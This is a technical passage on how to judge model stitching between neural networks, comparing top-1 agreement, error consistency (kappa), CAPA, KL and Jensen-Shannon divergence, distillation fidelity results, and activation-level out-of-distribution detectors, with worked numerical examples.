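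Suppose two networks each misclassify 500 of 10,000 images and share 250 of those errors. Both are right on 9,250 images and both are wrong on 250, so the observed consistency is 0.95. If their errors were independent, they would share about 25, and the expected consistency would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Independent errors would give a kappa of zero, so the two cases differ by 0.47 in kappa but only 0.045 in raw consistency.

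*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which, on each image, one network either copies the other's outcome, right or wrong, with probability $p$, or answers independently. If the two networks are equally accurate, kappa equals $p$. A kappa of 0.47 is then what one would see if the stitched network copied the receiver's outcome on 47% of images and answered independently on the rest. This interpretation is useful even if no copying takes place.

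If the accuracies differ, kappa equals $p$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch, and it can't reach 1. For a receiver at 95% and a stitched network at 90%, the highest possible kappa is 0.64. If only one network makes errors, kappa is zero however many it makes, and if neither does, kappa is undefined. These properties are awkward for stitching, which often changes accuracy.

Under Klein and colleagues' model, $p$ can be calculated without the factor, as the stitched network's error rate on the images that the receiver gets wrong minus its error rate on the images that the receiver gets right. In the example above, this is 250/500 − 250/9,500, or 0.47 again. This difference is easier to interpret than kappa when the accuracies are unequal, but a stitched network with fewer errors than its receiver still can't reach 1, because it must get some of the receiver's errors right.

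### Sharing the wrong answer

If the receiver calls a cat a dog and the stitched network calls it a truck, error consistency counts the image as a match, because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise the measure for this. (Their illustration, two models that are always wrong in different ways, doesn't quite work, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero. Two models that are right on the same half of the images and wrong in different ways on the other half make the point.)

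A simple supplement is to count the shared errors where both networks pick the same wrong class. With ten classes and evenly spread mistakes, two unrelated networks would pick the same wrong class on about one shared error in nine. In the example with 250 shared errors, that is about 28 images. Matching on 200 would be much stronger evidence that the receiver's late layers were behaving as before. Kappa is 0.47 in both cases, while top-1 agreement is 94.5% with 200 matching errors and 92.8% with 28.

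One in nine is probably too low a baseline for shared errors on real images. Most classifiers that misclassify a photograph of a cat will label it a dog, so two networks with little in common may still give the same wrong answer. A better baseline is how often the receiver gives the same wrong answer as another network of similar accuracy.

Researchers also apply Cohen's kappa directly to the predicted classes. Chance agreement is then calculated from how often each network predicts each class. With ten equally common classes it is 10%, so the example with 200 matching errors gives (0.945 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.94. The same predictions give a kappa of 0.94 or 0.47, depending on which version a paper uses. The version on predicted classes does not correct for how often two networks would agree simply because both are accurate.

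Goel and colleagues built a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also distinguishes between wrong answers. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), and they designed it to compare language models on multiple-choice questions, but they also define a version for classification. It has the same form as error consistency, with different ingredients. For $K$ classes, let $h_k(x)$ and $g_k(x)$ be the probabilities that the stitched network and the receiver give to class $k$. Then

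$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k h_k(x)\,g_k(x), \qquad c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar h\,\bar g + \frac{(1-\bar h)(1-\bar g)}{K-1},$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar g$ are the average probabilities that each network gives to the correct class. The observed term is how often the two networks would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected term supposes that unrelated networks spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, which has the cat-and-dog problem again.

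The measure also works on predicted classes alone, by giving the predicted class a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the running example, it is 0.43 if 200 of the shared errors match and 0.26 if only 28 do, while error consistency is the same in both cases. With two classes there is only one way to be wrong, so this version reduces to error consistency.

CAPA, the probabilistic version of error consistency, needs more care because a model can score well below 1 even when compared with itself. Goel and colleagues give an example with two images and two classes. One model gives the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first class is correct only for the first image. Both models choose it for both images, so error consistency is 1, but CAPA is 0.21 because their confidence differs. By the same formula, the first model compared with itself scores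 only 0.49, so 0.21 is not as low as it looks.

Goel and colleagues prove that the CAPA score stays below 1 unless the models are completely confident. For example, if a two-class model always gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, its agreement with an identical copy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This equals the agreement expected by chance under the formula, so the score is zero. Anyone using CAPA to judge a stitch therefore first needs to calculate the receiver's score against itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* uses a rescaled version of the same overlap, called agreement probability, which equals 1 for identical outputs.

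### Whose errors to expect

A stitched network's errors can come from the sender's early layers, the connector or the receiver's late layers, and only some of them indicate a mismatch. Suppose the sender's early layers give the same activations for a particular deer and a particular horse. The connector can't restore the lost information, so the stitched network will give both animals the same answer and be wrong about at least one, even if the intact receiver gets both right. The deeper the cut, the more of the sender's processing the stitched network inherits, so its errors may resemble the sender's more closely.

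The sender's other errors arise in its late layers, which fail to extract the answer from activations that contain it. The stitched network doesn't use those layers, so it won't necessarily repeat the errors.

Comparing the stitched network with the receiver alone can't show which errors it inherited, so it should be compared with the sender too. In an invented example with 10,000 images, the sender, receiver and stitched network each make 500 errors, and the sender and receiver have 250 of their errors in common.

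| Images | Number | Stitched network wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents wrong | 250 | 200 |
| Only the receiver wrong | 250 | 40 |
| Only the sender wrong | 250 | 160 |
| Both parents right | 9,250 | 100 |

The stitched network shares 240 errors with the receiver, for a kappa of 0.45, which is slightly below the 0.47 between the two parents. It shares 360 errors with the sender, for a kappa of 0.71. The stitched network therefore shares most of its errors with the sender, as one would expect from a working stitch at a deep cut, so the lower kappa with the receiver does not by itself show that the networks are incompatible.

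The 100 errors on images that both parents get right are more worrying, since they weren't inherited from either parent. They could come from a connector that is too simple or badly trained, or from one that sends the late layers activations unlike any they received before. Many such errors are a better reason to suspect the stitch than low agreement with the receiver.

A connector trained on true labels may also compensate by repairing mistakes that both the sender and the receiver make, which would lower the count in the first row of the table. A lower count isn't proof of compensation, since the sender's activations may contain information that its own late layers failed to use.

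How much weight agreement deserves depends on the training objective. Under hard labels, low agreement on errors may reflect the training rather than the representations. Soft labels reward agreement directly, which makes the test partly circular, but less so if the receiver classifies all its training images correctly, as large image classifiers often do. Its predicted classes on those images are then the true labels, and its mistakes appear only faintly, in the probabilities it gives to other classes. If a stitched network repeats the receiver's mistakes on new images, most of that behaviour must therefore come through the late layers. Under direct matching, any agreement is a by-product of fitting the activations.

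### Reference values and the stitching plot

An agreement score needs a reference point, and the natural ceiling is the score of the identity stitch, which joins a network to itself at the same layer. Full agreement is possible there, so any shortfall comes from how the connector was trained rather than from the representations.

In practice the shortfall can be large. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* reports an identity stitch of ViT-Base, a vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. Soft-label training failed to find the trivial connector, which the paper treats as a failed sanity check for that network. Hard labels can also move an identity stitch away from the ceiling. Smith and colleagues' digit-shape network gained 1.7 points when stitched to itself, so the stitched network could agree with the original on at most 98.3% of images. The appropriate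 ceiling is therefore the score that an identity stitch reaches with the same objective and data.

The other reference value is the agreement between the two intact networks. When the cut is at the end, the stitched network is the sender, so its agreement with the receiver equals this value. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* calls the value $Q$ and plots agreement against the number of layers taken from the sender. The curve in this *stitching plot* runs between the two reference values, from 100%, where the whole network is the receiver, to $Q$, where it is the sender. According to the paper, the transition should be smooth if the networks are similar. The paper plots agreement probability, but top-1 agreement or kappa would work as well.

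The plot helps interpret a middling score. If $Q$ is 91%, then 93% agreement is expected at a late cut, but at the first cut it means that replacing a single layer makes the network disagree with the receiver almost as often as the sender does. A score well below $Q$ means that the stitched network agrees with the receiver less than the sender does, and so resembles neither parent closely.

The curve does not have to be smooth or stay above $Q$, even for good matches. For example, a connector trained on soft labels at the last cut is in effect a new output layer fitted to imitate the receiver, so the stitched network may agree with the receiver more than the sender does. The curve would then drop to $Q$ at the final point.

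In the paper's experiments, ordinary stitching produced curves that ran roughly between the two ends for most pairs of networks. The main exception was the sender trained on pictures with an added pixel pattern. With direct matching, its agreement with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network often fell below the expected path, then recovered in the deeper layers, or only at the last layer in the transformers. The shape of the curve therefore gives some evidence of a false match, but a test at a single deep layer could miss it because of the recovery.

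Networks that differ only in their random seed make a particularly useful reference pair, because a criterion that rejected them would be too strict for most purposes. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* includes such pairs, with the same receiver and a different sender in each of three runs. The value of $Q$ for seed pairs depends on the dataset, the architecture and, most of all, the accuracy, so researchers should measure it on the networks they stitch.

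Networks with different designs can share many errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared standard image classifiers on altered pictures, where accuracy was low enough to leave plenty of errors. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in family and depth. On another set of altered pictures, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate brain, had a kappa of 0.711, while pairs of people averaged 0.331. Networks trained on the same photographs seem to misclassify many of the same pictures, so a stitched network might have a high kappa with its receiver without having inherited anything from it. This is another reason to compare that kappa with the one between the sender and the receiver.

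Geirhos and colleagues also warn that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort use different procedures to produce the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

### Sampling error when errors are few

When two networks each have 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, their error consistency depends almost entirely on the 500 or so images that each gets wrong. Klein and colleagues found that published values usually came without an estimate of uncertainty, and they recommend bootstrapping. This method draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, keeping both networks' results for each image together, and then recalculates error consistency. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values give a 95% confidence interval.

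Estimates of kappa are imprecise when the networks make few errors, even on a large test set. If two networks share half their errors and each makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, kappa is about 0.47, and a standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.04. With 1,000 images at the same accuracy, each network makes 50 errors and the interval is about ±0.13. At 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 images, each makes only ten errors and the interval is roughly ±0.3.

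Klein and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. At 400 images, the interval still covered about 0.2 units of kappa, and it was wider for networks close to perfect accuracy. Bootstrapped values were also too low in that range, because one of the networks made no errors on some of the redrawn test sets, which makes kappa zero. They suggest using at least 1,000 images per comparison and networks with an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Many stitching experiments exceed that limit, since ordinary networks are well over 90% accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A harder dataset would give more reliable comparisons than more images of the same kind.

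Their reanalysis of a well-known benchmark, which had ranked 52 networks by their error consistency with people, suggests that kappa can resolve large differences but not small ones. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Likewise, in a stitching plot, a large drop in kappa after one cut may be real, while a difference of a few hundredths between adjacent cuts probably isn't.

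Klein and colleagues' significance test checks whether two networks are more consistent than unrelated ones would be. Almost any two competent networks pass, so it is more useful to test whether the stitched network's kappa with the receiver exceeds the sender's kappa with the receiver. Both values should come from the same resampled images, so that an unusually hard sample affects them equally. Bootstrapping the images does not measure how much the result would change if the connector were retrained, which requires several training runs.

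### The four constructed cases

The cases constructed by Smith and colleagues test these criteria. The values below are deduced from the accuracies they reported and are not published measurements of agreement. The values for the first case assume that the cut is before the first block.

| Constructed case | Accuracy of stitched network and receiver | Possible top-1 agreement | Possible kappa | Result |
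|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network into digit-shape network | 99.9% and 97.8% | 97.7% to 97.9% | −0.002 to 0.085 | Passes on agreement |
| Colour patches into greyscale digit network | 100% and unknown on these patches | The receiver's accuracy on patches, probably about 10% | 0 if the receiver makes any errors | Should fail |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | No image for the receiver to classify | None | None | Can't be tested |
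| Network stitched to itself with shifted labels | 99% on shifted labels and 99% on true labels | At most 2% | About 0 | Should fail |

The second case should fail because there is no reason to expect the greyscale digit network to classify a red patch as "0" or a green one as "1". The stitched network always predicts the class assigned to the colour, so the two agree only when the receiver predicts that class too. If the receiver put every blank patch in the same class, they would agree on 10% of patches. Top-1 agreement is better evidence than kappa here, since kappa is zero for any stitched network that makes no errors, including a compatible one.

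In the shifted-label case, each network matches its own labels on 99% of images, so the two must give different answers on at least 98%. The low kappa depends on scoring both networks against the same labels. If the stitched network were scored against the shifted labels and the receiver against the true ones, a connector that only renamed the classes would reproduce every one of the receiver's errors and have a kappa of 1.

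Agreement misses only the colour-into-shape case. Both networks are right on about 98% of images or more, so they can't disagree often. Given their accuracies, agreement can vary by only 0.2 points, whatever the connector does. Kappa is low, but it has to be at these accuracies, because the receiver makes 220 errors in every 10,000 images and the stitched network makes only 10.

Comparing both parents hints that something is wrong. The colour network is 100% accurate on these images, so its agreement with the digit-shape network is 97.8%. The stitched network's agreement with its receiver is within 0.1 points of that, even though the cut is before the first block. On a stitching plot, the curve would have fallen to $Q$ almost immediately.

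But a true match might score much the same. The digit-shape network stitched to itself reached 99.5% accuracy, so its agreement with the receiver could be anywhere from 97.3% to 98.3%, a range that includes every score the false match could get. The self-stitch makes only 50 errors per 10,000 images, so it can reproduce at most 50 of the receiver's 220. When connectors are trained on true labels, neither agreement nor kappa reliably separates true matches from false ones.

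Training the connector on soft labels or by direct matching should give a clearer answer, because neither method rewards it for correcting the receiver. The digit-shape network stitched to itself could then reproduce nearly all of its 220 errors, if training found a connector that changes almost nothing. The colour network could not, unless it passed on traces of the digit's shape, because the receiver's mistakes depend on the strokes of particular digits, which are unrelated to the background colour. Raw agreement would still be about 98% for the colour network and close to 100% for the digit-shape network, but kappa would be near 0 and near 1 respectively, and 220 errors are enough to distinguish these kappa values.

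## Comparing the full output distributions

Top-1 agreement compares only the class that each network ranks highest. Two networks that both rank "cat" highest may still give it different probabilities and rank the other classes differently. Comparing the probabilities of all classes gives information about every test image, including the large majority that both networks classify correctly.

### Three measures of the difference

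The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the receiver's probabilities $g$ to the stitched network's probabilities $h$ on one input is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,h) = \sum_k g_k \log\frac{g_k}{h_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Each class is weighted by the receiver's probability for it, so swapping the two networks generally gives a different number. The divergence has no upper limit, because the ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large when the stitched network gives almost no probability to a class to which the receiver assigns high probability.

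The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both properties by comparing each network with their average, $m = (g+h)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(g,h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,m).$$

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* uses agreement probability, which rescales the overlap in Goel and colleagues' measure:

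$$\text{agreement probability} = \frac{g^{\top}h}{\max(g^{\top}g,\; h^{\top}h)}.$$

The numerator is that overlap, and the denominator keeps confident inputs from dominating the average over a test set. Suppose two networks agree exactly on each of two images, with a top probability of 0.99 on one and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the other. The plain overlaps are about 0.98 and 0.34, so the confident image would contribute about three quarters of the total even though the networks match perfectly on both. Dividing by the denominator gives both images a score of 1.

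In the table below, the receiver assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes. Every stitched output has the same top class as the receiver, so top-1 agreement is perfect.

| Stitched network's output | Change from the receiver | KL (nats) | JS (nats) | Agreement probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Slightly less sure | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.91 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Much less sure | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.69 |
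| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Second and third choices swapped | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.98 |
| 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | Same order, flatter probabilities | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.82 |

The second output is much further from the receiver than the first on all three measures. Under KL, the swap is also further from the receiver than the first row's slight loss of confidence, but under agreement probability it is closer, because the top class supplies most of the overlap. Agreement probability therefore mainly reflects the top class and the confidence in it, while KL is more sensitive to how a network ranks the wrong classes.

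### Confidence, calibration and temperature

Comparing how the two networks rank the wrong classes could help to expose a false match. A network that recognises digits by shape might assign some probability to 8 when shown a badly written 3. A stitched network that preserves information about the strokes should do the same, but there is no reason to expect this from one that identifies the digit by its background colour. The rankings can be compared even on images that both networks classify correctly.

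Well-trained networks often put very little probability on classes other than the top one, though. If the receiver's probabilities are 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, swapping the last two changes the KL divergence by only 0.002 nats. Raising the temperature makes such differences visible. A network computes its probabilities from raw class scores called logits, and dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The last row of the table shows the receiver's own output at a temperature of 2. With both networks at a temperature of 4, the same swap changes the KL divergence by 0.032 nats, about eighteen times as much.

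The temperature is then part of the criterion, and different choices may rank the same stitches differently. Stanton et al. (2021) note in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training at a very high temperature amounts to matching the logits, with every class counting equally however small its probability. A comparison at such a temperature would include differences between classes that both networks give very low probability.

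Confidence can also differ for reasons largely unrelated to the representations. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) separates calibration from fidelity, or closeness to another network's predictions, and lists KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence as measures of fidelity. If a two-class receiver always answers with 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, a stitched network that gives the same answers with 90% confidence is better calibrated, but its KL divergence from the receiver is 0.071 nats. A single overall scaling error in the connector could produce this difference.

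One way to check whether the stitched network differs from the receiver mainly in confidence is to fit a temperature for it on held-out inputs and report the divergence before and after. If most of the divergence disappears, the stitched network ranked the classes much as the receiver does but was too confident or not confident enough.

Two very different stitches can have the same average KL divergence. If the receiver assigns a class a probability of 0.99 and the stitched network assigns it 0.0001, the KL divergence on that input is about 9 nats. Ten such inputs in a thousand produce an average of 0.09 even if the outputs on the other 990 are identical. A mild loss of confidence on every input could produce the same average. Jensen-Shannon divergence limits the contribution of those ten inputs to the average to 0.007, and the spread of values across inputs would reveal them under either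 measure.

### When the score is also the training target

A low divergence is weaker evidence for a connector trained on soft labels, because the training minimised that very quantity. The soft-label loss on one input splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k g_k\log h_k \;=\; -\sum_k g_k\log g_k \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,h).$$

The first part on the right, the entropy of the receiver's output, is the term that the connector cannot affect.

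Published cross-entropy values include the receiver's own entropy. For the receiver in the table this is 0.80 nats, so a perfect copy would have a cross-entropy of 0.80, not zero. Csiszárik and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy to the receiver next to relative accuracy, along with a baseline in which the sender's activations enter the receiver without any connector. That baseline averaged 6.99 for their ten-layer network and 4.69 for ResNet-20. A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would score only 2.30, so the untranslated activations led the late layers to confidently wrong predictions. A stitch can improve greatly on such a baseline and still produce outputs far from the receiver's.

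A connector trained on soft labels is trained to lower the divergence, so a low value on its training images shows only that training worked. On new images of the same kind, a low divergence shows that the imitation generalises, but not which cues it depends on. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* found that connectors trained on soft labels could use planted pixel patterns that neither network had seen in its own training. Evaluations therefore need to check the divergence on inputs where such cues are absent or misleading, and to include measures that the connector was not trained on, such as shared errors.

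As with shared errors, a low divergence is stronger evidence of similarity after direct matching. A high divergence is weaker evidence of a difference after training on hard labels, because these labels push the probability of the true class towards 1 even on images where the receiver is uncertain.

### Lessons from knowledge distillation

Researchers had already found a gap between good accuracy and faithful imitation in knowledge distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Soft-label stitching is distillation in which only the connector's weights can change.

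Stanton and colleagues separated the student's accuracy on new data from its fidelity to the teacher, which they measured by top-1 agreement and average KL divergence. In an easy case, they trained a small digit classifier on 200 images, reaching 84% to 86% accuracy, and distilled it into an identical network using 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, including many that the teacher got wrong.

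The result was different for ResNet-56, a larger classifier, on CIFAR-100. Student and teacher again had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. Adding generated images to the training set brought the student closer to the teacher, but agreement stayed far below 99%. With few extra images the student was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as its fidelity improved. A student that is more accurate than its teacher cannot be an exact copy, just as a stitch with a negative penalty cannot be an exact reproduction of its receiver.

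Fidelity and accuracy rose together when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which performed better than a single student easily could. How well accuracy indicates fidelity therefore depends on how good the teacher is compared with a student trained alone.

Stanton and colleagues considered several explanations for the poor copies. Giving the student more capacity had very little effect, and similar results appeared with another architecture, on ImageNet and on film reviews. That left two explanations. The student might match the teacher on the training images but differ on other inputs, because those images don't fully determine the teacher's behaviour. Or training might fail to make the student match the teacher even on the training images. They identified the difficulty of optimisation as a key cause, and added in a poster that better training data can make optimisation even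 harder.

A control used in knowledge distillation would transfer to stitching. To test whether a student resembles its teacher specifically, one can train another student in the same way from an independent teacher and compare the two students' fidelity to the original teacher. For stitching, one would join the same sender to a second receiver trained from a different random seed. If this network's outputs are as close to the original receiver's as those of the network stitched to the original receiver, the low divergence reflects the general similarity of good classifiers.

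They also found that, on subsets of CIFAR-100, students distilled on the teacher's own training images were more accurate but less faithful than students distilled on reserved images, and that combining the two sets worked best. Stitching experiments often train the connector on images that the receiver has already fitted, so reserving some images for the connector might give a more faithful copy.

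Later work has mostly added evidence that fidelity and performance can differ. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between teacher-student agreement and student performance in language models. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that minimising KL to a teacher transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. Calibration depends only on the output probabilities and the labels, so a student with zero divergence on every input would have the same calibration as its teacher. If a well-calibrated teacher has a badly calibrated student, that is therefore a sign that the student hasn't fully matched the teacher's output distributions.

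*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, concludes that a retained score alone should not be the default evidence of successful distillation. The same objection applies to relative accuracy in stitching.

### Hard labels against soft labels

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of labels matters for a connector. Csiszárik and colleagues found that results under the two kinds of labels correlated very highly, and they saw no difference in their main observations. They often reported relative accuracy because it was easier to interpret than cross-entropy. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* found that the two kinds of labels can behave differently. It uses agreement probability partly because top-1 accuracy can overlook differences on individual inputs.

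These findings conflict less than they seem to. Two methods can correlate perfectly across layers while one is always a few points worse, so a high correlation does not make them interchangeable. The experiments also differed in difficulty. Csiszárik and colleagues mainly joined convolutional networks of the same design trained on the same data. Soft labels from a receiver that fits its training images well are close to the hard labels, so the two objectives should lead to similar connectors. The later paper included a sender trained on misleading cues, larger transformers and ImageNet images, where soft and hard labels can differ more.

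The amount of data may matter too. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on different amounts of the teacher's data, using either the true labels or the teacher's outputs. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, students trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, while those trained on the teacher's outputs reached about 60.8%. With the full dataset, the advantage of training on outputs shrank to 2.1 points. Spreading some of the true labels' probability evenly over the other classes gained only about half a point in both cases, so most of the benefit with little data came from something specific to the teacher's probabilities.

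If this carries over, hard and soft labels should differ most for large connectors fitted on few images. An affine map between the 768-dimensional token vectors of ViT-Base has over 590,000 parameters, compared with a few thousand in a small convolutional connector. But nobody has tested this explanation on connectors, and those experiments trained all of the students' weights, not just a connector.

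The clearest sign of a problem with soft labels is that the identity stitch of ViT-Base failed on ImageNet-100. Training did not find the trivial connector, even though it would have given a divergence of zero. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* reports a much weaker form of the same effect for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100.

The failure is more puzzling because the paper began training from a least-squares fit to the receiver's activations on 500 training samples. In an identity stitch, this fit should already be close to the trivial connector at most cuts, because each image contributes many tokens or grid positions. If so, training moved the connector away from a nearly perfect solution. This may be because the soft-label loss constrains only the outputs, so many connectors can fit the training images equally well but behave differently on new ones.

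Measuring the identity stitch's divergence on both the connector's training images and test images can distinguish between Stanton and colleagues' two explanations. If the divergence is near zero on the training images but large on the test images, the training data did not determine the right connector. If it is already large on the training images, the optimisation failed. In either case, the identity stitch's divergence is the baseline for judging a stitch between two different networks.

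### Using KL divergence to choose where to stitch

In *KLAS* (2026), Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues use KL divergence before building any connector. They want to combine pretrained networks into new ones with a better trade-off between accuracy and the computation required. Three sizes of the Swin image transformer alone allow 1,152 stitches, too many to train and compare individually.

Their method attaches a linear probe to every block of each network and trains it to predict the true class. For sender block $i$ and receiver block $j$, they compute the average KL divergence from the sender's probe output to the receiver's, which they write as $\Theta(P_i^f, P_j^g)$. They then divide it by the divergence between the probes at the receiver's blocks $j$ and $j+1$:

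$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{\Theta(P_i^f, P_j^g)}{\Theta(P_j^g, P_{j+1}^g)}.$$

A low score is good. The numerator is small when the two blocks lead to similar class predictions, and the denominator is large when the receiver's next block changes the predictions a lot, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign that that block can absorb a mismatch. Without the division, choosing the pairs with the lowest KL divergence did worse than an existing rule of thumb that joins networks of adjacent size, because KL values for different receiver blocks are not directly comparable.

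On Swin networks, the score had a 0.84 correlation with the accuracy lost relative to the receiver, compared with 0.42 for the mean squared difference between activations and 0.28 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of representational similarity. With the same amount of computation, the selected networks were up to 1.21 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than those chosen by the rule of thumb.

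When Sanyal and colleagues trained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.19, so most of KL's predictive power came from class information. This is narrower than their claim that KL captures both representational and functional similarity. Two blocks can produce the same probe output from quite different activations. The colour and digit-shape networks would presumably do so wherever both have separated the classes, and their scores would favour stitching them.

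Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks for 50 epochs before measuring their accuracy. This is sensible for an engineer, who wants the combined network to work and welcomes adaptation that helps. But as evidence of compatibility, the correlation of 0.84 only shows where stitching will work well after fine-tuning, not where the receiver's behaviour is preserved.

### Language models

Divergence measures seem well suited to language models, because the models output a probability for every possible next token and there is often no single right answer. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) defines the divergence over whole strings, which must be estimated because we can't sum over every string. For a given text, however, we can calculate the exact divergence between two models' next-token distributions at each position, using probabilities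 that both models already output.

Stitching studies rarely seem to compare full output distributions. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. They fitted affine connectors in both directions to the other model's activations, with a penalty that encouraged the two connectors to undo each other. They then measured cross-entropy on real text, with the actual next tokens as hard labels. The language-model test in *KLAS*, which joins two Llama models, scores answers by their word overlap with reference answers.

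Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to the originals', but in all six stitches the loss was higher than that of either original model. With GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, the loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the sender and 2.77 for the receiver. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma feeding the 9-billion-parameter one, it was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the sender and 2.36 for the receiver.

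Those figures cannot show whether a stitched model makes the same predictions as its receiver. The loss it adds on real text equals the KL divergence from the receiver only if the text follows the receiver's probabilities. Suppose the next word is "tea" or "coffee" equally often, the receiver gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the stitched model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The two models have the same average loss, but the KL divergence is 0.08 nats and the receiver always favors "tea" while the stitched model always favors "coffee".

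## Checking the activations inside the receiver

A stitched network and its receiver share their late layers, so any difference between their outputs must come from the activations that enter those layers. Under compensation, the connector may supply activations that the receiver's own early layers never produce, but that the late layers still map to the right class. Checking the connector's output could therefore reveal compensation even when the stitched network's predictions look normal.

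Hernandez and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring how far their connectors' outputs lay from the receiver's activations, but the results were unclear. Balogh and Jelasity went further and trained separate networks to recognise the receiver's own activations. They used ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), all trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The ResNets averaged 93.57% accuracy and the transformers 88.86%.

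### Finding the matching layer

Balogh and Jelasity first ran two checks on the usual accuracy score. Within one network, every layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, and between two networks of the same design, every layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth. They stitched every block to every other block (eight blocks in a ResNet, twelve in a transformer) and counted how often the highest score fell on the expected layer.

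| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy, hard-label matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Relative accuracy, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA (no connector) | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
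| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

With connectors trained on true labels, only 51 of the 80 ResNet layers and 29 of the 120 transformer layers were most similar to themselves. With direct matching, every layer passed this check. Every label-trained connector started from the direct-matching solution, so the label training must have caused the failures. Between different transformers, no score was high, and label training was barely better than guessing.

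The failures arise partly because most pairs of layers had similarly high relative accuracy, so tiny differences can decide which layer comes first. A layer stitched to itself starts at 100%, and another layer overtakes it if label training raises the other layer's score to 100.1%. Such gains are plausible, since Smith and colleagues' digit-shape network gained 1.7 points when stitched to itself. The check therefore shows that accuracy after label training can't rank layers by similarity, but not that every high score is false.

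### A detector for unfamiliar activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that label training pushes the connector's output *out of distribution*, meaning outside the range of activations that the receiver produces on ordinary images. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer. The detector is a full-sized classifier that takes the layer's activations as its input instead of an image, and it first learns to predict the image's class from them. If $s_k(a)$ is the score that it gives to class $k$ for activations $a$, its energy is

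$$E(a) = -\log \sum_k e^{s_k(a)}.$$

The energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. With ten classes, a score of 25 for one class and 0 for the others gives an energy of about −25, while a score of 5 for every class gives −7.3. In a second stage of training, Balogh and Jelasity also ran 300,000 unrelated images through the receiver. They trained the detector to keep its energy below −25 on activations from CIFAR-like images and above −7 on activations from the unrelated ones.

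The detector then scores connector outputs, which it never saw in training. The resulting AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen activation from the receiver itself. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two completely.

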